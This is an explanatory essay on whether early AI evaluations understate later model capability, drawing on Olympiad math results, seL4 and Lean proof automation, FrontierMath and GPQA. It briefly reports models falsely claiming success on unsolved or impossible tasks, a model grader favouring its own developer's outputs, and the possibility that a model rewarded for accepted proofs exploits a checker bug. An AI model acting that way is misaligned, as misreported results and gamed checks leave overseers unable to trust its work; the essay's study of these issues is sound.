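# Do early evaluations of language models on expert technical tasks understate what later models can do?

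## What an early evaluation measures and how it can mislead

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven language models the six proof problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the country's best high-school students. Most of the models earned less than 5% of the points, and they concluded that current models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning". Within months, several AI systems had achieved gold-medal-level results on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which is harder to enter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the main changes since January 2025.

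Petrov and colleagues ran an evaluation, which is a test of particular models, in a particular setup, on a defined set of tasks. They gave each model each problem four times with an instruction to write a full proof, and judges with Olympiad experience marked each proof out of seven. The problems and the marking scheme together form a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models.

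Developers release models in generations, as when OpenAI followed GPT-4 with GPT-5, and they often sell smaller, cheaper versions alongside the main one. The frontier model at a given date is the most capable one then available to the public. Identifying it requires a ranking, which *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) takes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number for general ability.

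The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "capability" as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The tester controls many of those conditions. Elicitation is everything a tester does to improve a model's performance, including wording the prompt, allowing time for reasoning, providing tools, allowing repeated attempts and training the model further. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools, see the results and work in many steps. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends a level of elicitation that fits the question, which need not be the maximum. A test of what ordinary users get should therefore resemble ordinary use.

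### Three things "understates" can mean

One way an early result can understate what AI can do is that the same model could have scored higher with better elicitation. This difference is called the model's elicitation gap, and the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) provides an unusually direct example. MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics competitions, had three leading models each write 32 solutions to each problem and pick their own best. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) tested the same three models on the same problems using a loop. The model writes a solution and improves it, then follows a second prompt to act as a strict marker and list every error and gap. It revises the solution and submits it again, and the loop accepts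 a solution only if it passes five checks out of five. Each model solved five of the six problems this way, without tools, web search or retraining.

Part of the explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro can spend at most 32,768 tokens (fragments of words) on reasoning in one query, which Huang and Yang found too few for a typical IMO problem. They also repeated the whole procedure an unstated number of times in search of a correct solution, which weakens the comparison. But MathArena later tested the loop on a university contest held after the code was public, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% inside the loop, compared with 57.7% on its own.

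A different claim is that better models already existed when the test took place. Petrov and colleagues initially graded six models, the best of which, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 2.0 points out of 42 (about 5%). Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the contest problems became public, but they added it to the evaluation only afterwards, and it averaged 10.3 points (about 25%). The initial grading therefore understated what publicly available models could do on these problems. If Gringras and Salahshoor's audit is right that academic papers typically test models well behind the frontier, the problem extends beyond this contest.

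Or the claim may concern models not yet released. DeepSeek's late May 2025 update of R1 averaged 12.6 points on the same six problems, compared with 2.0 for the original. The gain seems to come entirely from progress between versions, though the update came out after the problems and may have been trained on them, and the judges did not grade it fully blind.

### Adding up the parts

The following identity comes from no source and serves only as bookkeeping. Fix one benchmark and one scoring rule, and let "ability" mean the score a model would get with good elicitation. Then:

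*later frontier ability − measured ability = elicitation gap + distance of the tested model from the frontier + later progress*

The equation holds by arithmetic. If the four scores in the table below are a, b, c and d, the right-hand side is (b − a) + (c − b) + (d − c), which simplifies to d − a. The scores in the table are invented.

| | Setup | Problems solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| a | The tested model, one attempt, no tools | 12 |
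| b | The same model with a scaffold and several attempts | 30 |
| c | The frontier model of the same date, with the same help | 45 |
| d | The frontier model eighteen months later, with the same help | 80 |

The total shortfall is 68 points, of which the elicitation gap makes up 18, the distance from the frontier 15 and later progress 35.

These shares depend on which change is counted first, because the model and the setup interact. Suppose the frontier model of the day would have solved 20 problems with one attempt and no tools. If the change of model is counted first, the better model adds 8 points (from 12 to 20) and the better setup adds 25 (from 20 to 45). The total is still 33, but the setup now seems three times as important as the model, whereas the two were nearly equal when the setup was counted first.

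Real evaluations show that a limited setup can hide some of the progress between models as well as some of each model's ability. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests models on a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model it tried could finish the attack without a budget of at least 30 million tokens, and across its cyber tests, larger budgets also made the frontier appear to advance faster. In Huang and Yang's experiment, the loop instead closed a gap between models. GPT-5 led Grok-4 by almost 17 percentage points in MathArena's setup, but each solved five problems inside the loop.

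Gringras and Salahshoor use multiplication where the identity uses addition. In their illustration, nine separate shortcomings that each preserve 95% of a model's ability together leave 63% of it. They warn that this assumes the shortcomings are independent, when in practice a good setting on one can make up for a bad setting on another. Both calculations give only rough estimates.

Published results often don't show how much of a rise in scores comes from the models and how much from the scaffolds. In *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models to turn a description of a small program into a formal specification, working code and proofs that a computer could check. The best setups solved 1 of the 161 tasks. A year later, in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) reached up to 59 by the same criterion, but they used both newer models and scaffolds that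 could search a library of proofs and consult the proof checker as they worked. These effects can't be separated using the two scores alone. Sosso and colleagues also found that the benchmark's own reference specifications were arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 tasks, a finding that Thakur and colleagues reviewed and accepted. A model that reads such a task correctly can be marked wrong, and the identity has no term for this error.

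### A dated result is not a limit

Testers can improve their elicitation and choice of model, but they can't control later progress. If a team tests a current frontier model and elicits it well, a better model the following year doesn't mean the team made a mistake. The result becomes misleading when readers treat it as a limit on what later models can do.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) attributes part of the problem to wording. GPT-4o's score in September 2024 is an observation about one model, but writing that "large language models achieve" the same score makes a claim about a population that keeps changing. As Iacono puts it, "The experiment may remain valid while the sentence outgrows it". Pass rates, rankings and statements that AI can or cannot do a task are the most likely to become outdated, while findings about how people trust or use a system may hold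 for longer. Elapsed time is a rough guide at best, because how outdated a result is depends on how many model generations have come out since and how the tools around the model have changed.

Petrov and colleagues did fairly well by this standard. They named every model they tested and wrote about "current" models. They also suggested that existing training methods "may currently be insufficient" for work that needs detailed logical precision. This hedged claim may have been reasonable in 2025, but people tend to drop the hedge when they cite remarks like it.

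### The opposite error

Scores can also be too high. The questions may have been in the model's training data, or a tester may have tuned the prompts on the same questions used for the final score. In either case, the model will score lower on new questions. Even a high score without these flaws can be a poor guide to performance on real work, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". The bookkeeping above doesn't correct for any of these problems, because it takes scores at face value. The measured improvement will be too small if the early score is inflated and too large if the later one is.

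Some failures persist in later models. *LatentMD* (2026) tests models on a simple formatting task, in which they must enclose a formatted document in a marked-off block without letting marks inside the document end the block early. When the instructions required such a block, the original nine models failed 95.5% of the time. Six of seven newer models failed at rates between 96% and 99.7% on the same prompts, so two generations of models brought almost no improvement when the block was required. The task is far from expert work, however, and both groups failed far less often on a small set of more natural prompts.

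A more worrying candidate, closer to expert work, is the false claim of success. Petrov and colleagues noticed that their models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whether or not they had. More than a year later, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes similar behavior in models that detect that a task has no solution but still report it as solved. That evidence covers five families of problems, chosen partly with knowledge of how models behave on them, so it shows that the habit persists but not how common it is.

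Gringras and Salahshoor write, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." The best model may also fail a task that an old, small model failed without tools, and the only way to find out is to run the test again.

### What would count as evidence

The claim that early results usually understate later ability is partly trivial, because models have improved and a score of 1 in 161 has almost no room to fall. It is more useful to test how large the understatement is, how soon it shows and on what kinds of work.

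In judging whether early evaluations usually understate what later models can do, I think the choice of evaluations matters most. The famous cases are a bad sample because people remember early failures that a later model overturned and forget the ones that nobody revisited. A convincing study would pick its early evaluations without regard to how things turned out. It would run newer models on the same tasks in the original setup, then improve the setup separately, then check the gains on tasks written after the newer models finished training. If most scores rose a lot and the gains held on the new tasks, that would support the claim. Evidence against it would include scores that stayed flat over several generations, gains that vanished on new tasks, and early successes that failed once people relied on them.

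Most of the available evidence falls short of this standard but still has some value. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) compares real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those of newer models, and the failure rate drops from 41.7% to under 10%. Two kinds of failure, including answers that deliver more than the user wanted, make up a larger share of the remaining failures, but they may not have become more common, since there are far fewer failures overall.

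Changes in the tasks themselves cause more trouble. Engineers used a computer to help prove that seL4, the core of an operating system, is correct, and the thousands of small theorems in that proof can be used to test models. In an early study called Selene, GPT-4 proved 27.06% of a sample of 340 theorems. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports 51.67% for a small specialised model on a different selection of 660 theorems. The later model may well be better at this work, but the two percentages can't show by how much because the models were tested on different theorems.

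## Machine-checked proofs about software, 2024 to 2026

seL4, the operating-system core (or kernel) behind both of those tests, decides what every other program on a computer may touch. It has about 8,700 lines of C, and *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* puts the original proof effort at about 20 person-years. Zhang, Lu and Duan (2024), in *Selene*, separate out two parts of the work on correctness. Writing down what the kernel should do took seven person-months, and proving that it does so took 11 person-years. The second part is the one researchers have tried to hand to language models.

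### From specification to checked proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, with a computer checking every step of the proof. The specification for the seL4 kernel describes each kernel operation in the language of Isabelle, a proof assistant (software that checks formal proofs).

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem about an operation in the seL4 kernel as its running example. A program on seL4 needs a token called a capability before it can use a piece of memory or a device, and this operation swaps two of these tokens. The theorem states that if the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers (addresses that lead to nothing valid) before a swap, it contains none afterwards. Such theorems have the form {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true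 when the program C starts, Q is true when it ends.

A proof is a series of commands to Isabelle, and the human proof of this theorem has three. The first replaces the name of the swap with its definition. The second works backwards through that definition, using theorems the team had already proved about storing a capability. The third ends the proof once nothing is left to prove. After each command, Isabelle shows the proof state, which is what remains unproved, and it rejects any command that breaks its rules of logic. Other theorems connect the specification to the C code. The whole collection is roughly 200,000 lines long.

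Petrov and colleagues needed expert judges to mark Olympiad proofs, whereas a checker such as Isabelle can mark a model's proofs by accepting or rejecting them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, thinks this suits language models well because it "doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", since the checker rejects the bad proof and the model tries again. Repeated attempts also mean something different here, because a proof that passes on the fiftieth attempt is as good as one that passes on the first, and a working engineer would have the same checker.

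Testers still have to check for skipped proofs and memorized ones. Isabelle has placeholder commands that let a user skip a proof, so Zhang and colleagues counted any attempt containing one as a failure. seL4's proofs are public, so a model might reproduce one from its training data. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4's proofs often differed in approach from the human-written ones, which makes memorization an unlikely explanation for most of its successes.

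### The early scores

Zhang and colleagues collected 5,464 theorems from seL4, leaving out any with a human proof longer than 20 lines, and tested models on a sample of 340. They gave GPT-4 five worked examples and the new theorem. Each attempt had to produce the whole proof without feedback from Isabelle on any step. GPT-4 proved 20.6% of the sampled theorems with one attempt and 27.06% with five.

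GPT-4 succeeded much less often on theorems with longer human proofs. With five attempts, it proved 51.8% of the theorems with one-line human proofs, 12.5% of those with proofs of two to six lines, and one of the 59 with proofs of seven to twenty lines. The last group shows a floor effect, where a test is so hard that models of different ability all score near zero. Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 proved any theorems in that group on a single attempt, although GPT-4 was clearly better on the easier ones.

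He and colleagues report two other early results. Two small open models trained on proofs from FVEL, a larger benchmark that covers all of seL4, proved 88 of 1,077 test theorems. In a study of FSCQ, a file system verified in the proof assistant Rocq, the success rate was 38% with models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Most of these percentages come from different test sets, which vary widely in difficulty. When He and colleagues gave GPT-4o a Selene-style prompt on FVEL's theorems, it proved 5.6% of them, about a fifth of GPT-4's best-known figure on Selene's sample. A newer model from the same company is unlikely to be five times worse at proofs. Selene's sample is easier, with one-line proofs making up 41% of it.

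The table groups the seL4 results by test set. The Selene figures are totals over Zhang and colleagues' four categories of theorem.

| Test set | System | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Selene, 340 theorems | GPT-4, one attempt | 20.6% |
| | GPT-4, five attempts | 27.1% |
| | GPT-4, shown similar theorems, with one chance to repair | 32.6% |
| FVEL, three held-out sets | GPT-4o, Selene-style prompt | 5.6% |
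| | FVEL's trained Mistral-7B, writing whole proofs | 7.8% |
| | Sledgehammer, no language model | 40.3% |
| | Qwen3-1.7B, step-by-step search with tools | 70.4% |
| | Mistral-7B, step-by-step search with tools | 77.6% |
| 660 theorems from seL4's "Important Theories" | AutoReal-Prover | 51.7% |

Later papers cite different figures for the Selene result. He et al. give 20%, which is correct for one attempt, and *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* gives 27.06%, which is correct for five. Neither paper mentions the 32.6% that GPT-4 reached with a little help.

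### Ten times the score from the same small model

Zhang et al. had suggested letting the model see the proof state after each step, since people don't write long proofs without seeing it either. He et al. did this with Mistral-7B, the small model from 2023 that FVEL's developers had also used. They trained it on FVEL's training theorems to suggest only the next step from the current state.

Their search then works in rounds. The model proposes 128 next steps for each of up to five promising proof states, and Isabelle runs them. If a step fails because it names a theorem that doesn't exist, a simple rule substitutes the closest real name. Other tools look for counterexamples and discard any state that can't lead to a proof. The program ranks the surviving states by the probability the model gave to the steps that led to them, and continues from the best. If the search stalls, it passes the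 16 best states to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that sends a goal to automatic theorem provers.

The filtering removes many of the steps the model proposes. On one theorem about adding signed numbers, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicate states, and a counterexample ruled out more than half of the rest.

On FVEL's test set, the number of proved theorems rose from 88 to 811. He and colleagues report this as 89.0%, but their counts imply about 82% after excluding those of the 1,077 theorems that are no longer valid. The rate was 77.6% across all three held-out sets and 69.8% on the set drawn from parts of seL4 absent from the training data. Almost all of this gain is elicitation gap, in the terms of the earlier identity, because the underlying model was no newer.

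Sledgehammer proved 40.3% of the theorems without a language model, five times as many as FVEL's trained model. As a measure of how far computers could automate seL4 proofs, the early model scores understated even what Isabelle's existing tools could do.

There are reasons to discount the 77.6% somewhat. He and colleagues state a two-hour limit for every method, but their average successful proof took 139 minutes, so some of their runs went well past it. The theorems they proved also account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs, and success falls to around 20% where the human proof is longer than ten lines. Most importantly, people had already broken the kernel's correctness into thousands of small theorems and stated each one, and the tests don't measure whether a model could have done that.

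AutoReal-Prover reached its 51.67% by a different method. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 200,000 proof steps with explanations, so that it could write a complete proof without consulting Isabelle while writing it. They also supplied definitions and earlier theorems relevant to each target. Similar help raised GPT-4's success on one-line proofs from 41.7% to 52.5% when Zhang and colleagues gave it the facts that the human proofs had used, as far as they could trace them. They describe the higher figure as a potential upper limit. AutoReal-Prover also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three security-related projects outside seL4, so its skill carries over to some extent.

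### What newer models added

Neither of the two best seL4 systems is a frontier model, so their scores are weak evidence of progress between model generations. Better evidence comes from *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, in which Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave off-the-shelf models formal specifications and asked for both the code and a proof that it meets them. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. On the narrower task of verifying existing Dafny code, the researchers report that progress in language models raised the best score from 68% to 96% within a year.

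Scores differ between languages partly because the software automates different amounts of the proof. Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, and the programmer adds hints where the solver fails. In Lean, the model usually has to write out much more of the proof. The three sets of tasks also aren't identical, so 27% and 82% don't measure the same ability. The test on which current models score 96% is nearly saturated, so it can barely measure further improvement.

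He and colleagues include two models that were near the frontier, but only as an illustration. They asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 to prove the theorem about swapping capabilities, with web search turned off. Both models spent roughly a minute reasoning, identified the seL4 setting and produced proofs that Isabelle rejected. The proofs misused a command specific to this kind of proof and cited theorems that don't exist. Several rounds of repair using Isabelle's error messages didn't help.

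This is good evidence that in early 2026 a capable general model could fail a three-step seL4 proof when working from memory. It can't support a success rate, because it covers only one theorem, which He and colleagues chose to show why their method was needed. A model that invents theorem names lacks a way to look them up, which the scaffolds that Sosso and colleagues used on CLEVER provided. With access to the seL4 library and a live copy of Isabelle, either model might have finished the proof in minutes or might still have misused the command, but He and colleagues didn't test this.

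Reports from people using agents support the first outcome more than the second. When Claude Code was still new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* said it could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed a human "project manager". By February 2026, the formal-methods company Theorem had used frontier models to translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean, with verification, using about two person-days of human effort. Theorem estimates that the work would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand.

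### Whole programs, and Fermat's Last Theorem

In October 2026 Theorem and Anthropic moved from verifying textbook exercises to verifying widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

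The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it unusual inputs to try to make it crash. Each library has one or more small test programs that pass it these inputs, and Claude's proofs cover 239 of these entry points. A fuzz test that finds nothing shows only that the inputs it tried caused no crash, while the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions for every input under the size limit, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives as 64 MB.

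*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a result about 900 times the length of the seL4 proofs. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a figure of a billion lines for what appears to be the same project. Length is a poor measure of achievement because machine-written proofs can be very wordy, and because Claude and the seL4 team proved different things. The seL4 team showed that the kernel does what its specification describes, while Claude showed that programs don't crash, which is a much weaker property but valuable for security.

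The guarantee also applies to a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor and a simplified Linux environment. RISC-V is easier to describe formally than x86, which most servers and desktop computers use. This restriction may not last long. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program running as a Linux process. The proof covers only that program, and experts guided the models that helped produce the proof.

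The other large result of 2026 is in mathematics, but the task was again to write a proof that a checker accepts. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard began rewriting it in Lean in 2024, which people expected to take years. In August 2026 Claude did it in 11 days. According to Anthropic, dozens of agents working in parallel proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, using about six billion output tokens. The model was internal and roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

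Claude followed a published simplification of Wiles's proof and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects, but this time nobody had divided the work into small theorems in advance. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally suggested priorities. The agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves, which is a part of the job that the seL4 benchmarks leave out. They usually checked that each statement was true before trying to prove it, and this caught several false ones early.

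The agents' own time estimates were also too pessimistic. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

### What people still have to judge

A checker establishes that a proof matches its statement, but not whether the statement is the right one. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a model could prove this in a line or two. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

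Mistakes like this can raise or lower a test score, because a specification that is too weak makes the task easier than it looks and a false one makes it impossible for any model. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in half of CLEVER's reference specifications. The seL4 benchmarks largely avoid impossible tasks, because Isabelle once accepted a proof of every theorem in them and experts had worked on the specifications for years before any model was given them.

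The big successes of 2026 have short goals, which is probably not a coincidence. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that Claude's statement of it matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library. "This program doesn't crash" is nearly as short, once somebody has described the machine. But even the simplest abstract specification of seL4 takes about 3,000 lines, and somebody has to decide whether every line describes the kernel people want.

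Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and models of the software. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but their reasoning is sound. Their example is an engineer who had Claude translate a codebase into Lean and got 16 sets of fixes for real bugs from a couple of short prompts. They write that this is a fine way to find bugs but doesn't establish that the code is correct, because the translation may differ from the code and the properties checked may be the wrong ones.

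One response is to have the model do fewer of the steps. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) use conventional tools to translate production cryptographic code into Lean, take the specifications from existing libraries, and use AI only to find the proofs. Anthropic and Leip start from the compiled program, so a compiler bug can't undermine the result.

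A proof about a program doesn't rule out bugs in the software the program relies on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The attack exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code for the compiled program. jmason.ie (2026) quotes a count of 105 million executions with no memory errors in the verified code itself.

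Proof checkers can also have bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a short, invalid proof that Lean accepted because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1. Anthropic had run Claude's proof through two independent external checkers, so this kind of bug is much less of a concern for that proof. The risk to benchmark scores seems small so far, but a model that gets enough attempts and is rewarded for every accepted proof might stumble on such a bug.

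### Model, method and budget

The gains are easiest to separate in Selene, because Zhang and colleagues mostly changed one thing at a time. With one attempt each, GPT-3.5 proved 12.4% of the sample and GPT-4 proved 20.6%, a gain of about 8 percentage points from the better model. Giving GPT-4 five attempts added about 6 points. Showing it similar theorems and letting it repair a failed proof once added 12 points.

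Some of that last gain came from giving the model a second try. In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to try again without showing it Isabelle's error message. This added 11 theorems to the original 70, compared with 21 when GPT-4 saw the message. They describe the benefit of plain retrying as limited, but over the whole sample it accounts for about half of the repair round's gain.

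The model accounts for almost none of the difference between FVEL's 7.8% and He and colleagues' 77.6%. The effects of method and budget are harder to separate, since a search that requests 128 candidate steps at a time uses far more computing than writing out one proof. But more computing would have helped little without the step-by-step design. He and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement when they gave the methods longer than two hours.

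The rise from 68% to 96% in Dafny is the best sign in this record that newer models by themselves make a large difference. The model presumably contributed much to Anthropic's results too, but there everything else changed at the same time. The early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed when the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which, lets agents search for existing results, and speeds up Lean. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform, credits it with making the proof possible. That may well be right, but Anthropic's account doesn't give the model or the token budget of the failed attempts, so the comparison isn't controlled.

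A smaller experiment suggests that an enormous budget isn't always necessary. Anthropic's researchers used Prove2Me and three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

None of these studies tested a 2026 frontier model on the 340 theorems in Selene, the oldest of the seL4 tests, with the original prompt and five attempts per theorem. Doing so would take 1,700 model calls.

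## Mathematics and science tests, and how fast their early scores dated

Progress is better documented in mathematics than in software verification, because Epoch AI, the research group behind the capability index mentioned earlier, has tested new models on the same benchmark, FrontierMath, since late 2024. The best score rose from 2% to 94% in under two years, partly because the test changed.

### Questions with a single right answer

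Mathematicians wrote the original FrontierMath problems for the benchmark and kept them almost entirely private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 had 300 problems, and in mid-2025 Epoch AI added 50 harder ones as Tier 4. A model can run Python code while it works and must submit a short program that returns the answer. It gets one point for a right answer and none otherwise, regardless of its reasoning, so the writers needed answers that nobody could guess. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), one of the Tier 4 writers says each answer had to be a single exact number of about 20 digits or more.

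The same writer recalls a feeling at the launch that the problems would stay difficult for models for years and that models wouldn't score above 5%. Scientific American took the first scores to show that the models "lacked the ability to reason". That doesn't follow, because most people who can reason would score zero on FrontierMath.

| Date | System | Setup | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
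| Late 2024 | Best model at launch | Preliminary version | 2% | |
| December 2024 | o3 | OpenAI's own | 24% | |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | Special rules: capped output per request, failed requests went straight to scoring | | 2% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Standard | 24.8% | |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Standard, with ten times the token budget | 38% | 19% |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | Its own tools, no token limit | | 48% |
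| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected problems | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026 | Best model | Not stated | 94% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | | 98% |

OpenAI's 24% for o3 isn't comparable with the other scores. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives the standard ranking as of September 2025, with GPT-5 first at 24.83%, followed by o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and o3. Since o3 ranked below Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 10%, it seems to have done less than half as well there as in OpenAI's own run. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more compute, or that the difference came from the problems, since OpenAI ran 180 of them and the standard test has 290. A graph combining the two sources would show scores almost unchanged over nine months, at 24% and then 24.83%, although the standard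 test showed fast progress in that period.

Leaked problems may explain some of the rise in FrontierMath scores, but they can't explain most of it. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), had access to nearly all the problems and solutions, with a verbal agreement not to train on them. Only OpenAI had this access, and Claude Fable 5 comes from a competitor. In the *AI co-mathematician* (2026) evaluation, Epoch AI's staff entered the problems, so Google's developers never saw them.

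The changes to the test matter more. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold, to a million, because models kept running out. In June 2026 it released a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar. If every error had made a right answer count as wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the original. So the jump from 40.7% at the end of 2025 to Claude Fable 5's 87% is partly a correction of earlier scores that were too low. *The Epoch Brief* doesn't state how much of the jump is due to that correction.

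A score from one run also understated what models could already do some of the time. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by October 2025, a month after GPT-5 scored 24.83%, models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once.

Even with all these discounts, the early scores were soon badly out of date. Epoch AI had said that some Tier 4 problems might stay "unsolved by AI for decades". Fourteen months after Epoch AI fixed the set, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, which means missing about one problem on a test this small. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports 94% on the easier tiers, having expected 32% by the end of the year.

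Scores on the best-known science test, *GPQA* (2023), rose similarly. Rein, Hou and colleagues had people who held or were working towards PhDs write its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the right field answered 65% correctly, and skilled people from other fields got 34% with unlimited use of the web. GPT-4 scored 39%, only 14 points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. By the end of 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on the benchmark's hardest subset.

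### Written proofs

A right answer can come from bad reasoning, so scores on final answers were weak evidence of whether models could write a proof. Petrov and colleagues tested proof writing on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The seven weakest of their eleven models wrote 168 solutions between them, and one earned full marks. The judges most often blamed flawed logic. Models would call a crucial step trivial, or check a pattern on a few small numbers and declare it true in general. Most also tried the same wrong approach in all four attempts at a problem.

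Some of these faults look like side effects of training. Developers had trained models to put a final answer in a box so that a program could check it and reward the model. On one problem, QwQ, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly worked out that every even number satisfies the conditions, then boxed 2 as its answer. Training a model out of a habit like this is probably much easier than teaching it an ability it lacks.

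Four months later, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that weren't available to the public each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, scoring 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Both solved the first problem, which was the easiest for humans, but Epoch AI notes that no public model solved it on MathArena. Neither experimental system found the right final answer to the sixth problem.

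Google had trained its system on more data about proving theorems, and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints on IMO problems. But Huang and Yang's loop solved the same number of problems with public models, so much of the difference that July between the companies' systems and the public models was an elicitation gap, meaning it came from how the models were prompted and run.

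A year later, several systems solved even the hardest problem, earning all 42 points at the July 2026 IMO, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI progress. Commercially available models had also improved. Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO and the best open model scored 44.6%. The 95% is a blog's secondhand figure for a new set of problems, but the best public model at the time of the 2025 contest had scored about 25%.

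Research problems were still harder in June 2026. First Proof, a team of mathematicians, asked colleagues in many fields for problems and accepted only publicly available models and systems. The entrants were ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems from university groups. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that experts spent two days marking the answers, and that the best entrant got six or seven of the ten problems right. The count is uncertain because the experts passed any proof that a journal would accept with minor revisions, and some answers were borderline.

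### Checking proofs and papers

Having a model do the marking would save that labour, but in 2025 models were poor markers. Petrov and colleagues gave three of them a marking scheme, a correct solution and an example. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while human judges had given them 0.9. Claude 3.7 was about as generous. The newer o4-mini's marks were much closer to the judges', but after adjusting for the human marks, it gave solutions from OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than solutions from other companies' models.

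Huang and Yang's loop worked even though it also used a model to mark proofs, which models seemed to do badly. This may be because the loop requires five passes in a row, and repetition can make a weak check strong. Suppose a correct proof passes one check 90% of the time and a flawed proof 50% of the time. Five checks in a row would let through 59% of the correct proofs and only 3% of the flawed ones. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the checks are independent, which is optimistic because a model may overlook the same gap every time.

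By October 2026 models could solve nearly any olympiad problem, but they still lagged at marking solutions. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, matching each error to a deduction in the marking scheme. Two experts marked the 48 resulting solutions. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is the level expected by chance, and larger disagreements count for more. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts that well. The experts' marks are an imperfect standard, since the two gave exactly the same mark only 58% of the time.

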